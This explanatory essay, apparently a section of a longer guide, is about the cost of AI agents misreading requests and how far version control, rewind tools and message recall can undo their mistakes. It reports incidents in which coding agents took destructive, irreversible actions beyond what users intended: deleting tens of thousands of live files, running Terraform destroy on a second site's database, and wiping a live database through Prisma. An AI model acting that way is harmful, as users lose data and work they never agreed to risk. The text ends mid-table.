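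### Expected regret

Tsvilodub and colleagues use a closely related quantity to explain when people ask for clarification. Let g be a goal the speaker might have, P(g) its probability, and U(g, a) how well action a serves it. Then:

regret(g, a) = max U(g, b) − U(g, a), taking the best available action b for goal g

expected regret(a) = sum over all goals of P(g) × regret(g, a)

(The published formula has "arg max", which would give the best action itself. It needs "max", the value of that action.)

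If each goal corresponds to one reading of a request, regret is zero when the agent has understood the user and D when it hasn't, so expected regret equals expected error cost. The two can differ when the request is a poor way to reach the user's goal, because regret is measured against the best available action and error cost against the action the user asked for. For the best action under uncertainty, expected regret equals what Raiffa and Schlaifer called the expected value of perfect information.

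#### The bartender experiment

In Tsvilodub and colleagues' first experiment, 125 people read short scenes such as one in which a customer asks a bartender, "What drinks do you have?" They chose one of four replies: list everything, name only one kind of drink, name only the other kind, or ask what the customer would like. Each person saw four scenes, one for each combination of two conditions:

- Customers were equally likely to want either kind of drink, or almost certain to want one of them.
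- The bar had two drinks of each kind, or four.

With eight drinks in total, uncertainty about the customer made the odds of participants asking a clarifying question about five times higher (95% credible interval roughly 2 to 12). Uncertainty had no clear effect on those odds when there were only four drinks. Participants instead became more likely to list all four, because this took little effort and was sure to include what the customer wanted.

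The model accounts for this pattern by comparing the regrets of two replies. Naming one kind of drink has an expected regret of ε, the chance that the customer wants the other kind. Listing everything has a regret of δ, the effort of the longer answer. The best reply is the one with the smaller regret, so its regret is high only if the customer's wishes are uncertain and the list is also long.

The researchers fitted the model to the answers and estimated ε at 0.49 for an uncertain customer and 0.17 for a predictable one, and δ at 0.32 for eight drinks and 0.11 for four. The expected regret is therefore 0.32 with an uncertain customer and eight drinks, 0.17 with a predictable customer and eight drinks, and 0.11 with four drinks and either customer. With these estimates, the model gives a 62% chance of a question with an uncertain customer and eight drinks, and 44% with four drinks.

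The model fitted the data significantly better than versions that ignored either uncertainty or effort. It predicted the rate of questions well, but not the full pattern of answers. When participants had no reason to prefer one kind of drink, they tended to name the kind the story had mentioned last.

#### The cabinet experiment

The second experiment is closer to an agent's situation because people were given instructions they could act on. The researchers recruited 120 people and excluded two who failed attention checks. In one scene, a friend in a kitchen with one, two or three closed cabinets says, "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" Participants used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate how likely they were to open each cabinet, ask which one, or do something else.

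Mistakes also varied in severity. Opening the wrong cabinet hardly matters, but in another scene a misreading could mean breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. Some requests were unclear about which object the speaker meant, and others about how or by when to do something.

Some uncertainty raised the rating for a clarifying question by about 20 points, but more uncertainty did not raise it further. Ratings for acting directly fell by about 26 points when there was some uncertainty, and by another 8 when there was more. Tsvilodub and colleagues interpret this to mean that people first decide whether they know enough to act, and then compare the possible actions. Part of the fall may simply be because someone willing to open any of three cabinets has to divide their ratings among them.

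When a mistake would be costly, the rating for asking rose by only 4.5 points and the rating for acting fell by 6.6. Both effects are credible, but they are small given how much worse it is to demolish a door by mistake than to open a cabinet. Participants didn't have to pay for any damage, so the results may understate how much cost matters in practice.

The researchers fitted their model only to the bartender experiment. The cabinet experiment would have required a common scale for wasted time and irreversible damage, and they saw no obvious one. The formula for D has the same difficulty, although writing every term in dollars makes it harder to notice. The experiments support the idea that uncertainty and cost both affect whether people ask, but they don't show that people calculate anything like a dollar value for D.

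*One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) tests language models by extending regret to longer exchanges. It defines the user's possible intentions in advance and rewards the whole dialogue, so a question's value depends on whether it reduces uncertainty about what the user meant.

### Multiplying ratings

Estimating five quantities for every action takes effort, so engineers often use a shortcut called failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). A team lists the ways a product or process could fail and rates each from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence (how often the cause arises) and detection (where 10 means existing checks are very unlikely to catch the problem). The team then multiplies the three ratings to get a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000, and traditionally addresses the failures with the highest numbers first.

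The method dates from 1949 and spread from the US military to other industries, according to Barsalou's *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority* (2022). It seems sensible given the formula for D, because severity corresponds roughly to r, occurrence to the probability of a misreading, and detection to 1 − q. Multiplying the three gives the expected residual loss, which is most of the cost in the message and payment examples.

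But the ratings are not those quantities. A failure rated 10, 2 and 2 scores 40, while one rated 4, 4 and 4 scores 64 and gets attention first. *FMEA Alignment VDA and AIAG* (2018), VDA QMC's slides on a draft of a new handbook, defines a severity of 10 as a danger to people's safety or health, and a 4 as an appearance, sound or feel that most customers find unacceptable.

An article in Quality Digest, a magazine about quality control, explains the underlying mistake. The ratings are ranks, which show the order of failures but not how far apart they are. A severity of 10 is worse than a severity of 5, but not necessarily twice as bad.

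Some invented values show how much this matters. Suppose that:

- a severity of 10 means a loss of $1 million and a 4 means $1,000;
- an occurrence rating of 2 means one case in 10,000 and a 4 means one in 1,000;
- a detection rating of 2 means that 10% of errors get through and a 4 means that 30% do.

The failure rated 10, 2 and 2 then has an expected loss of $10 per case, and the one rated 4, 4 and 4 has an expected loss of 30 cents, so the product of the ratings puts them in the wrong order. If a severity of 4 meant $100,000 instead, the second failure's expected loss would be $30 and the product would put them in the right order. Nobody can tell from the ratings alone whether the order is right.

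Multiplication also leaves out w, h and u. This hardly matters for the payment, but it matters for the draft because most of the draft's cost is wasted work.

#### What replaced the product

The car industry's guidance had already moved away from relying on the product. *Potential Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2008), a manual from the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG) in the United States, advised against using it as the main measure of risk or setting a threshold above which a team must act. In 2019 AIAG and VDA, the German car industry association, published a joint handbook that replaced the product with a rating called action priority.

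To find the action priority, a team looks up the three ratings in a table that covers all 1,000 combinations. Gray (2019), in *AIAG & VDA FMEA Handbook*, a presentation for AIAG, explains that the table gives most weight to severity, then to occurrence, and least to detection. The result is one of three levels:

- High: the team must improve the way it prevents or detects the failure, or document why the present controls are adequate.
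- Medium: the team should do one or the other.
- Low: the team may make improvements but doesn't have to.

Barsalou compares ratings of 10, 6 and 2 with ratings of 2, 6 and 10. Both sets multiply to 120, but the first, for a dangerous failure, now gets High priority, while the second, for a barely noticeable one, gets Low.

The table doesn't correct every case. In Barsalou's version, both 10, 2, 2 and 4, 4, 4 have Low priority, so the new method ties the two failures instead of putting the dangerous one first. A low priority also doesn't mean a low risk. According to VDA QMC's slides, the levels rank the need for action, which may be low because the existing controls are good.

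Barsalou also simulated 10,000 combinations of ratings. About 8% of the combinations with High priority had a product below 100, so a team that acted only on products of 100 or more would have missed them. About 13% of the combinations with Low priority had a product of at least 100. The methods can therefore disagree, but the simulation used every rating equally often, which would not happen in a factory, so these percentages do not estimate how often the methods would disagree there.

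#### Ratings for AI agents

Similar ratings have begun to appear in work on agents. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) rates failures by how widely the harm could spread, whether it can be reversed, how much autonomy the agent has, and whether anyone could detect the problem before it does harm. The paper describes these ratings as illustrative judgements that nobody has validated.

*Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) adapts failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to sort problems found while an agent is running. The method assesses severity, probability and exposure. Exposure covers how many parts of a system a failure affects and how long the effects last. Four severity levels, taken from a US military standard, determine who deals with the problem.

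In a test on simulated audit documents, fixed rules sent 243 critical findings to people and 10,210 marginal ones to automatic tracking. This left people far fewer findings to review, but the test doesn't show that the rules picked the right ones. The researchers had planted errors in some documents, and their monitors couldn't distinguish these from clean ones because faults in how the system's parts fitted together hid the difference.

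An agent deciding whether to act can reasonably use a table of levels instead of D when the dollar values would be guesses. The table works best if whoever writes it starts from actual losses and probabilities and then groups them into levels, so that someone can check what each level means.

### Averages and rare large losses

The payment's D of $1,045 is the average of two equally likely outcomes. If someone reverses the payment, the mistake costs 10 + 10 + 50 = $70, and otherwise it costs $2,020. Out of 1,000 requests, the agent would misread about 100. About 50 of those mistakes would cost $70 each, and about 50 would cost $2,020 each.

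A much larger but rarer loss can also have the same expected cost. A 10% chance of losing $1,045 and a 0.1% chance of losing $104,500 both have an expected cost of $104.50. A company that makes 100,000 payments a year, each with a 0.1% chance of the larger loss, would expect about 100 such losses a year, and its total would be within 20% of the average in most years. A person with $110,000 who makes one such payment has a 0.1% chance of losing almost everything.

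One way to account for this is to measure each loss relative to what a person has, as the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli proposed in 1738. He suggested using the logarithm of wealth, which makes losing half of one's money equally bad for rich and poor people. For this person, a 10% chance of losing $1,045 is then as bad as a certain loss of about $105, and a 0.1% chance of losing $104,500 is as bad as a certain loss of about $329. The two risks have the same average loss, but the rarer one is about three times as bad on this scale.

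The calculation also understates the company's risk because it assumes that mistakes are independent. If the agent misreads one supplier's name the same way every time, the company could suffer a hundred large losses in one week.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines a safety score by multiplying the probability that an agent breaks a rule by the average severity when it does, then subtracting the result from 1. The paper leaves this score out of an agent's overall reliability rating, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1% could still get a good average.

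Rabanser and colleagues' safety score has the same weakness on a smaller scale. It counts a violation as 0.25, 0.5 or 1, depending on its severity. An agent that commits minor violations in 4% of tasks scores 1 − 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.99, and so does one that commits severe violations in 1% of tasks. They also measure the frequency and average severity of violations separately, and both differ between these two agents.

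A similar approach works for a single action. The agent can record the largest plausible loss alongside the expected cost, and the user can set a limit on each. With a limit of $5,000 on the largest loss, the agent could make the payment that might cost $2,020 but not the one that might cost $104,500. The right limit depends on what the user can afford, which the agent usually can't infer from the request.

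Relying only on the largest loss would also be a mistake. In the Gmail example, wrongly archiving messages wastes 5 minutes of the user's time and wrongly deleting them wastes 60, so an agent that considered only the worst case would always archive. If there were a 99.9% chance that the user wanted the messages deleted, archiving would waste an average of about 5 minutes per request, while deleting would waste about 4 seconds.

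## Drafts and code under version control

Suppose a user asks an agent to "write to the landlord about the heating", wanting a polite question about how the thermostat works, and the agent drafts a complaint that threatens legal action. The user reads the draft, explains what they meant and gets a new one. This takes about two minutes, and the landlord never sees the complaint.

A misread draft usually does little harm because the user reads it before using it, and nothing outside the draft has changed in the meantime. The earlier numerical comparison therefore used zero harm before discovery and a 95% chance that someone catches the mistake in time. The main loss is the time spent reading and rewriting, which can add up. A forty-page report for the wrong audience may take an hour to read, and the user may need the right one by then.

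### When a draft does harm

If a user says "shorten this report to one page", meaning a separate summary, and the agent overwrites the only copy of a 40-page report, the user loses 39 pages. Many online word processors keep earlier versions, so the user can recover the pages there, but a text file on a laptop often has no such history. The agent can avoid the problem by writing the summary to a new file, which takes almost no extra effort.

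A user can review an agent's edits and miss a change in meaning. Suppose a user asks an agent to "tidy the wording" of a rental contract, meaning the punctuation, and the agent takes this as permission to simplify and turns "the tenant may renew for a year" into "the tenancy renews for a year". The new sentence reads well, so a user who is looking for clumsy sentences will probably approve it, and the landlord and tenant may not discover the difference until the first year is over. A display that marks every changed word would help the user more than rereading the clean text.

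Saving a draft can also expose it to other people before the user reviews it. Some websites automatically publish changes to files in a certain folder, and colleagues can read a shared document while the agent is still writing it.

### Recovering a lost draft

An agent can also destroy a person's unfinished draft. A user who says "close the tabs I'm finished with" may have a half-written job application in one of them. Waghmare and Sufi closed and reopened a test page in three browsers and found that whether the text comes back depends on details that neither the user nor the agent is likely to know.

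The page had four versions of a text box. One saved nothing, and another used session storage, which a browser keeps for a single tab. A third saved the draft on the computer at every change, and the fourth saved only the first edit. The page also had a rich editor, which allows formatting such as bold type, and it saved nothing. The table shows how much of the draft came back.

| How the page saved the draft | Reopen closed tab (Chromium, Firefox) | Reopen closed tab (Safari) | Open the address again (all three) | Restart the browser (Chromium, Firefox) |
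|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text box, nothing saved | All | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Text box, session storage | All | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Text box, saved at every change | All | All | All | All |
| Text box, first edit saved | All | First edit | First edit | First edit |
| Rich editor, nothing saved | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Not tested |

Only the page that saved at every change restored the whole draft by all of these routes, and even that failed when the browser restarted with a different user profile. In Chromium and Firefox, a plain text box was empty if the user retyped the address instead of reopening the closed tab, although the text was still recoverable.

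Waghmare and Sufi's experiment was small, with two invented drafts and one repeat of each case. They ran Chromium and Firefox without a visible window but operated Safari through its normal menus, so the differences may come from the set-up as much as from the browsers. They didn't test crashes or websites that save drafts on their own servers, or measure how often people lose drafts. Still, the results show that one label for "close tab" can't be right everywhere. Their own registry lists the action as hard to recover, which is too strict for a page that saves constantly and arguably too lenient for the rich editor.

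### Commits, branches, merges and reverts

Programmers face the same problem with every file they edit, and most use version control, usually Git. Git keeps a project's history in a repository, which on a programmer's own computer is normally a hidden folder inside the project.

A commit is a saved version of the project with a note on who made it and why. Before committing, the programmer chooses which changes to include, and Git holds these in a staging area. A branch is a sequence of commits. To try something out, a programmer can start a new branch without changing the main one. A merge brings the changes from one branch into another. If both branches changed the same lines, the merge stops with a conflict, and a person has to decide which version to keep.

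Git has two common ways to undo a commit. A revert adds a commit that makes the opposite change, so the mistake and its correction both stay in the history. A reset moves the branch back to an earlier commit. Suppose a branch has commits A, B and C, and B is wrong. Reverting B keeps C and adds a commit D that cancels B. Resetting to A takes both B and C off the branch.

How much these tools can undo depends on how far a mistake has spread. Suppose the owner of an online shop tells a coding agent to "remove the phone number from the sign-up form". She wants a shorter form for new customers, but her couriers still call existing customers when nobody answers the door. The agent thinks she wants phone numbers removed from all of the shop's software.

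### An uncommitted edit

At first the agent has only changed six files on the owner's computer. One Git command restores them to the last commit, and no customer has seen the changes.

Going back to the last commit doesn't recover uncommitted work. If the owner spent the morning rewriting the checkout page and the agent then edited the same file, going back discards her morning's work along with the agent's. Git also can't restore a file that nobody added to the repository, and programmers often leave out files with passwords and local settings on purpose.

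Some coding agents have their own undo feature. According to Türkiye Gazetesi's *Yapay zeka ajanı 48 bin dosyayı sildi*, a Turkish news story that cites Claude Code's documentation, that agent's rewind feature covers changes made with its own editing tools, but not files it deletes, moves or copies by running terminal commands. Rewind can therefore restore a paragraph the agent deleted with its editing tools, but not a folder it deleted with a command.

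Someone else may also have edited the file since the mistake. Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways to undo an agent's edit in that situation:

- restore the whole file from a copy saved before the edit;
- restore it only if nobody has touched the file since;
- use a three-way merge, which compares the file before the agent's edit, just after it and now, and takes out only what the agent changed.

| Since the agent's edit | Restore whole file | Restore only if untouched | Three-way merge |
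|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has edited the file | Mistake undone | Mistake undone | Mistake undone |
| A colleague edited another paragraph | Mistake undone, colleague's work lost | Mistake remains, colleague's work kept | Mistake undone, colleague's work kept |
| A colleague edited the same line | Mistake undone, colleague's work lost | Mistake remains, colleague's work kept | Mistake remains, colleague's work kept |

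The three-way merge was at least as good as the other methods in every row. When the edits overlapped, it left the file unchanged for a person to sort out, which takes time but loses nothing. In another test, where the copy could not be saved beforehand, the system held back the agent's edit.

Each result was the same for all four test files, but these were variants of one design that differed in character set and line endings, so the agreement is weak evidence about other files. The edits also came one after another, so the test would not reveal any problems caused by a colleague typing during the restoration.

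### A local commit

Next, the agent commits its change on the owner's computer. A soft reset takes the commit off the branch but leaves the files and staging area unchanged, so the owner can inspect the change and commit a corrected version. When Waghmare and Sufi tried a soft reset after an ordinary commit, it restored everything they measured.

Undoing the agent's commit with a soft reset failed when the user was halfway through a merge. During a merge, Git records that the merge is in progress and which commit is being merged. The agent's commit completed the merge, and the soft reset then restored the branch, the staging area and the files, but not those records. The loss is easy to overlook because the files look right. If the user then commits, Git creates an ordinary commit with no link to the other branch, and the same conflicts may reappear at the next merge.

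A reset can also remove the wrong commit, because the usual instruction is to go back one commit from the latest. In one test, another contributor had committed after the agent, so the reset took the contributor's commit off the branch and kept the agent's mistake. The contributor's file was still on the disk, so a person could have committed it again. Checking that the agent's commit was still the newest prevented this error, but someone then had to undo the agent's mistake another way.

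Undoing a change to the staging area caused a smaller loss. Suppose the owner stages an early version of a page and keeps working on it, and the agent then clears the staging area. The page itself is unchanged, but the owner loses her selection of what to commit, and staging the file again selects the newer version. If she has rewritten the early version since staging it, she loses that version too.

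Waghmare and Sufi ran 16 such scenarios in Git and in SQLite, a small database program, with two sample texts each. They chose the scenarios to check particular claims about undoing, so a failure in both samples shows that the claim needs an exception, but not how often programmers would run into it.

### When the repository goes with the files

A local repository is of little use if the agent damages it too. In September 2026, a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reported that the deletion took 103 seconds.

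TechRadar's *'I broke something'* gives the fullest account. The developer had asked the agent to make 11 repairs to software for analysing stock-options data, working on copies and leaving the originals alone. Ten repairs went well, and the last involved clearing out and rebuilding a test copy of the project. That copy contained 614 "junctions", Windows folders that look ordinary but lead to another place on the computer, in this case the live files. When the agent emptied the test copy, it followed the junctions and emptied the live folders too. It deleted roughly 55,550 files, of which only about 7,300 should have been deleted.

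The deletion also damaged the Git repository. Git could still list thousands of files but could not restore them, because their stored contents and the history were gone. Infobae's *Un agente de IA de Claude borra miles de archivos en segundos* (2026) concludes that a local repository is not an independent backup. The backups that PocketOS lost with its database were not independent either.

The reports all rely on the developer's post, which has since disappeared from Reddit, and none includes independent confirmation. If the account is right, the agent understood the request but was wrong about the folders. An agent that misread "clean up the test copy" could have destroyed the same files, and Git could not have helped in either case.

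Many commenters blamed the developer for not sending copies to GitHub, a website that hosts repositories. Those copies would have preserved everything committed and sent, but not uncommitted work or any files the developer had kept out of Git.

### A shared branch

In the shop example, the agent pushes its commit, sending it to a server where two other programmers can fetch it. The history now exists on several computers, so an accident on one can no longer destroy it, but the copies also include the mistake.

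Resetting is now a poor choice, because colleagues who already have the commit may bring it back the next time they merge. The owner would normally revert the commit instead, which restores the lines the agent changed. If someone has edited those lines since, Git reports a conflict.

Git doesn't check whether the code still works after a revert. Suppose the agent replaced the code that handles phone numbers with a simpler "contact details" function, and a colleague has since built an order page that uses it. Reverting the agent's change removes the function and breaks the page, but Git reports no conflict because the page is in a different file. Tests may catch the problem before a customer runs into it.

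The revert also removes the part of the change that the owner wanted. The phone number returns to the sign-up form, and someone has to take it out again. If the agent had committed the form change separately, the owner could have kept it and reverted the rest.

Many teams require a colleague to review a branch before anyone merges it into the main version. This review is the main reason to expect that someone will catch a misreading in code in time, but the colleague may never have seen the original request. If the agent describes its change as "remove phone number", the code matches the description, and a careful reviewer could approve it. The owner is better placed to notice the mistake, even if she can't read code, because she knows about the couriers.

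The numerical comparison assumed that someone catches 90% of misreadings on a branch. It counted $40 of wasted work for the agent's time and the review, and a residual loss of $500 for a mistake that gets into the main version. In the coding experiment with planted defects, participants fixed only 39%. At that rate, the error cost of the code would be about $354 instead of $104. The defects in that experiment were subtle, and many misreadings are easier to see, so a given team's rate could be above or below 90%. A team could estimate its own rate by counting how many misread requests its reviews have stopped and how many turned up later.

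### A deployed release

The team merges the branch, and the shop's website switches to the new version. In many companies this step, called deployment, follows a merge automatically, so approving the code also publishes it.

The team undoes the change by deploying the previous version. New orders then include phone numbers again, but orders from the past two days still lack them. Couriers have already taken parcels back to the depot because they couldn't call the recipients. Version control stores past versions of the software, but not what customers did with them.

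The servers that run a website are not in the repository either, though a description of them may be. Terraform, a widely used tool, reads such a description and creates or destroys servers and databases to match. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* describes how the programmer Alexey Grigorev used Claude Code to move a website to Amazon's cloud service but forgot to supply the file in which Terraform records what already exists. The agent therefore duplicated existing servers and other resources. Grigorev stopped it, had it identify the duplicates and then gave it the missing file.

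Grigorev expected the agent to finish removing the duplicates before doing anything with the file. Instead, the agent ran Terraform's "destroy" command on everything the file described, including a second website and its database. This deleted two and a half years of records, along with the snapshots he had counted on as backups. This case is closer to a misread request than the Reddit case because Grigorev and the agent interpreted the scope of the clean-up differently.

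A saved Terraform description would have let him rebuild the servers and the database, but without their data. He recovered the records only with help from Amazon's support staff, which took about a day.

### A database migration

Removing phone numbers from the shop's software entirely means removing them from its database too. Programmers do this with a migration, a file of commands that changes the structure of a database, for example by deleting a column. The repository contains the migration file but not the customers' data.

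Suppose the agent's migration deletes the phone column and the 8,000 numbers in it. A revert restores the code that expects the column, and another migration can recreate the column, but it will be empty. Unless the shop has a backup, the owner has to ask 8,000 people for their numbers, and many won't reply. She would have had more time to notice the mistake if the team had released the new code first and deleted the column a month later.

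Waghmare and Sufi's SQLite tests show similar gaps on a small scale. When a tool created a table and they deleted it, the database usually returned to its earlier state. If the table numbered its rows automatically, an empty internal table stayed behind, which is harmless but means the restoration was not exact. If another user had added a row in the meantime, deleting the table destroyed that row. The database then looked exactly as it had before the mistake, so a check that compared only the two states would have reported success.

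The tool for changing data made its changes permanent before it returned a result, so the database's rollback command could not undo them. The repair that worked was to save the old value beforehand and write it back only if the row still held the agent's value. It left later changes to other rows intact, and if someone had since changed the same row, it kept the newer value.

#### The wrong database

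The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) reports that on 28 July 2026 a coding agent emptied the live database of a developer's personal website when it was only supposed to be comparing versions. The developer had connected the agent, Claude Opus 5, directly to the database and allowed it to fix problems on its own.

The agent used Prisma, a tool that helps programs work with databases. To work out what has changed, older versions can replay all past migrations in a scratch copy called a "shadow" database. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, explains that Prisma wipes the shadow database at the start of every run without asking. The agent gave the live database's address as the shadow database's address, so Prisma wiped the live database.

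Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, a Russian report on the case, writes that all 22 tables lost their contents, including nearly 130 entries about software tools, 21 comparison set-ups, user accounts and reviews. Prisma then rebuilt the tables, empty, from the migrations in the project folder. These were out of date and left out two tables, for blog posts and access keys. Version control can restore only the parts of a database's structure that the saved migrations record.

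The developer recovered 96 pages and had no backup for another 21, according to Rambler's *ИИ Claude удалил всю базу данных разработчика уже через 10 минут использования*. A program had generated the lost pages and could regenerate them within minutes, and the site had almost no users. The same mistake at a busy shop would have cost far more. The agent used the right command with the wrong address. As with the deleted files, the details come from the developer's own posts, and nothing in them suggests that the agent misread the request.

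People make this mistake too. In *Production PostgreSQL data wiped*, a request for help on Railway's forum, yousefnijim describes passing a live database to Prisma as the shadow database and mentions no agent. All 37 tables came back with the right structure, but the data was gone.

Madden argues that the tools, not the agents, are at fault for such losses, and the forum post gives this some support. He is also promoting Prisma's new version, which needs no shadow database. It checks that a database is at the expected starting point before changing it, and labels any step that destroys data. The check would stop a migration intended for a different version of the database, but not the shop agent's migration, which does what it was written to do to the right database. The label could still help, because an owner who sees that a change to a form will destroy a column has a reason to ask why.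 Madden concedes that no tool can restrain an agent that has the database's password and connects to it directly.

### What a revert leaves to pay

Reverting a commit takes seconds, but undoing a mistake in code can take longer. The table gives invented figures for how many minutes of people's time the shop's mistake would take up if someone discovered it at each of three points.

| Cost | Uncommitted edit | Shared branch | Deployed release |
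|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing the wrong change | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| Undoing it and checking the result | 1 | 15 | 30 |
| Reworking what colleagues built on it | 0 | 180 | 180 |
| Dealing with failed deliveries | 0 | 0 | 300 |
| Total | 11 | 245 | 560 |

On the shared branch, undoing the mistake is only 6% of the total cost. The largest item is the colleague's order page, which depends on how long the mistake stayed on the branch and how many people were working on nearby code. After the release, more than half of the cost comes from deliveries, which no Git command affects. The total doesn't include the time customers spend waiting for their parcels.

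The table leaves out the few minutes needed to remove the phone number from the form, because the intended change would have taken that time too.

### Rewinding the agent

Reverting restores the files, but the agent's conversation still contains its plan to remove every phone number, so the agent may resume that plan. Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, describe a system that restores both. Before each decision the language model makes, AgentRewind records the model's context and any changes to the files in the agent's working folder. When the agent judges that it isn't making progress, it picks an earlier point and writes a short note on what it tried. The system then restores the files and conversation from that point and adds the note, so that the agent doesn't repeat the attempt.

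Zhuang and colleagues tested this on 82 long engineering tasks, each with a hidden checklist. Whenever the agent submitted its work, it learned only the first item it had failed. Without rewinding, GPT-5.4 completed 62.2% of the tasks and the smaller GPT-5.4 mini completed 33.7%. Agents with AgentRewind completed more tasks than those that carried on, started again with notes from earlier attempts, or had a second model screen each action for safety.

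These results apply only partly to misreadings. The agent learned from the checklist that something was wrong, whereas an agent that has misread a request usually believes it has succeeded and has no reason to go back. In the shop, the owner would have to point out the mistake. Rewinding to just before the misreading, with her correction as the note, might then work well, but the experiment didn't test corrections from users.

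AgentRewind restores only the working folder and the agent's context. Zhuang and colleagues state that it can't undo network requests, calls to outside services or changes to programs running elsewhere. If the shop's agent had written its migration and run it on a database server, rewinding would remove the migration file but not bring back any phone numbers. Rewinding presumably wouldn't restore files outside the folder either, such as those the Reddit developer's agent reached through junctions.

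Rewinding can even add to the harm outside the folder. Suppose the agent places a test order with a supplier, then rewinds to a point before the order. The order still exists, but the restored conversation no longer mentions it, so the agent may place it again unless its note includes a warning. AgentRewind doesn't repeat anything from before that point, because it reads the earlier results from a log instead of rerunning the commands. Waghmare and Sufi mention another system, ACRFence, which records irreversible effects to limit what an agent repeats after rewinding.

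## Messages: information that cannot be recalled

If an agent misreads a request and sends a draft, the recipient may learn something they shouldn't know, act on it or pass it on, and deleting the message afterwards doesn't undo any of this.

A follow-up message can repair more of the harm from false information than from disclosure, which means giving information to someone who should not have it. Suppose an agent tells a client that a delivery due on Wednesday will arrive on Monday. The client loses nothing until someone waits for the lorry on Monday, so a correction on the Friday before prevents nearly all the harm. If the agent instead tells the client what another client pays for the same goods, the information is true and the client can't unlearn it. An apology may even make the client look at the price more closely.

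People can make some secrets worthless after a leak. The owner of a password can change it, and a bank can cancel a card number, but nobody can replace a medical diagnosis or the names of someone's children.

### Ways to take a message back

Many email programs can hold a message for a short time after the user presses "Send". If the user cancels it during the delay, the message is never sent, so nobody has read it. This is the only method that restores everything, but it works only if the user notices the mistake quickly.

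Suppose an agent misreads one request in a hundred, each wrong message costs $400, and users take an average of 10 minutes to notice. A 30-second delay would stop about 5% of the wrong messages and a 10-minute delay about 63%, by the undo-window formula. The longer delay saves an extra 0.01 × 0.58 × $400 = $2.32 per message, so it is worthwhile if arriving ten minutes late costs less than that on average. If a wrong message costs only $2, the extra saving is about a cent. A longer delay therefore makes more sense for a price list than for a thank-you note. Either delay works only if the user can see the messages waiting to be sent.

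Recalling a message means trying to remove it after it has arrived. The sender's system needs control over the recipient's mailbox, which it usually has only within the same organisation. Even then, recall can't erase what someone remembers reading or remove copies saved elsewhere. Some systems also notify the recipient of the attempt, which can draw attention to an email they might have ignored.

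A chat service can often delete a message for everyone, including people at other companies, because it stores the conversation for all of them. Patil and colleagues give deleting a Slack message as an example of undoing an agent's action, but deletion undoes the action only if nobody has read the message. The time limits for deletion depend on the service and often on an employer's settings, so an agent should check them before relying on deletion.

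Sending a link to a file instead of the file itself lets the sender withdraw access before anyone opens the link, and a log may show whether anyone has. Withdrawing access doesn't help once the recipient has downloaded a copy.

When none of these methods is available, the sender can only write again to correct false information or to ask the recipient to delete a secret. The sender usually can't check whether the recipient has complied.

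### What users have already seen

Brown and Patterson (2003), in *Undo for Operators*, described an email server whose operator could undo mistakes such as a badly configured spam filter. The undo has three steps:

1. Rewind: the system restores all its stored data from before the mistake.
2. Repair: the operator fixes the filter.
3. Replay: the system delivers the later mail again and repeats what users did with it, this time with the working filter.

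Restoring an ordinary backup would lose any mail that arrived after the backup was made. Replay keeps that mail because the system logs every delivery and user command as it happens.

Users may already have seen the results that the operator is undoing. Suppose the broken filter lets a fraudulent invoice through on Monday, and the operator repairs the filter on Tuesday. During the replay, the filter blocks the invoice, which disappears from the inbox. If nobody had opened it, this is what the operator wanted. But an employee who read it on Monday will wonder where it went, and may have paid it.

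Brown and Patterson's system therefore records what it showed each user and compares this with the result of the replay. If a message the user had seen has changed or disappeared, the system puts an apology and an explanation in the mailbox. If a user deleted a message after reading it and the undo changes that message, the system can cancel the deletion and let the user decide again, but it cannot cancel a payment the user made at the bank based on the old version.

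The same problem arises with senders. Suppose a wrong setting makes the server reject a customer's order. If the customer has already received the final failure notice, the system won't deliver the order during the replay, because the customer may have acted on the notice, for example by buying the goods elsewhere. The system typically holds back the final notice for four hours to give the operator time for repairs. In the meantime, it sends the customer a notice that delivery has failed but the server will keep trying.

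An agent could mark figures as "provisional until 5 p.m.", which gives the recipient a reason to wait before using them. This helps if the information turns out to be false, but it can't undo the disclosure of a secret.

Brown and Patterson believed that users would accept altered mailboxes if the system explained the changes. They cited virus and spam filters, which already replaced suspect messages with explanatory notes, but this doesn't show how people would react to losing a genuine message they had read. The system rewinds only its own mail store, so it cannot remove an email from another company's server.

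### Send the March figures to Chris

Suppose a sales manager tells an agent to "send the March figures to Chris". She means this March's sales figures and Chris in finance, who is preparing a report for the company's 12 directors. The agent could misread the request in at least three ways: it could send the right file to Chris in the warehouse, send it to a Chris at a competitor whom the manager once met at a trade fair, or send last March's figures to the right Chris.

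| | Chris in the warehouse | Chris at a competitor | Right Chris, last year's file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes | A short delay to the report; a colleague sees figures he may not need | Prices and customers that a rival can use | Wrong numbers in the report |
| Spread | Probably nobody else | Anyone the competitor tells | 12 directors, once the report goes out |
| Who notices | Either Chris | The competitor, who may keep quiet, or Chris in finance | Chris in finance, if he checks the year |
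| What a correction achieves | Nearly everything | Perhaps a promise to delete the file | Nearly everything until Chris uses the figures; less afterwards |

When the email goes to the wrong person, Chris in finance will eventually ask for his figures. That gives the manager a reason to check where they went, even if the competitor says nothing. When Chris gets the wrong file, the manager has no such warning, because Chris was expecting an email about the March figures and has received one.

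A quick correction also helps more when the email has the wrong file than when it goes to the wrong person. Say the agent sends the email at 9:00. If it contains last year's file, a correction at 10:00 takes Chris a minute to deal with. By 14:00 he may have built charts from the wrong figures and need an hour to redo them. By the next morning the directors have the report, and someone has to write to all 12 and find out whether they have made any decisions based on it. If the right file goes to the competitor instead and he opens it at 9:05, he has already seen the prices by the time a message arrives at 9:10, though the message may still stop him forwarding the file.

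Some invented numbers show which mistake deserves the most attention:

| Misreading | Probability | Error cost | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
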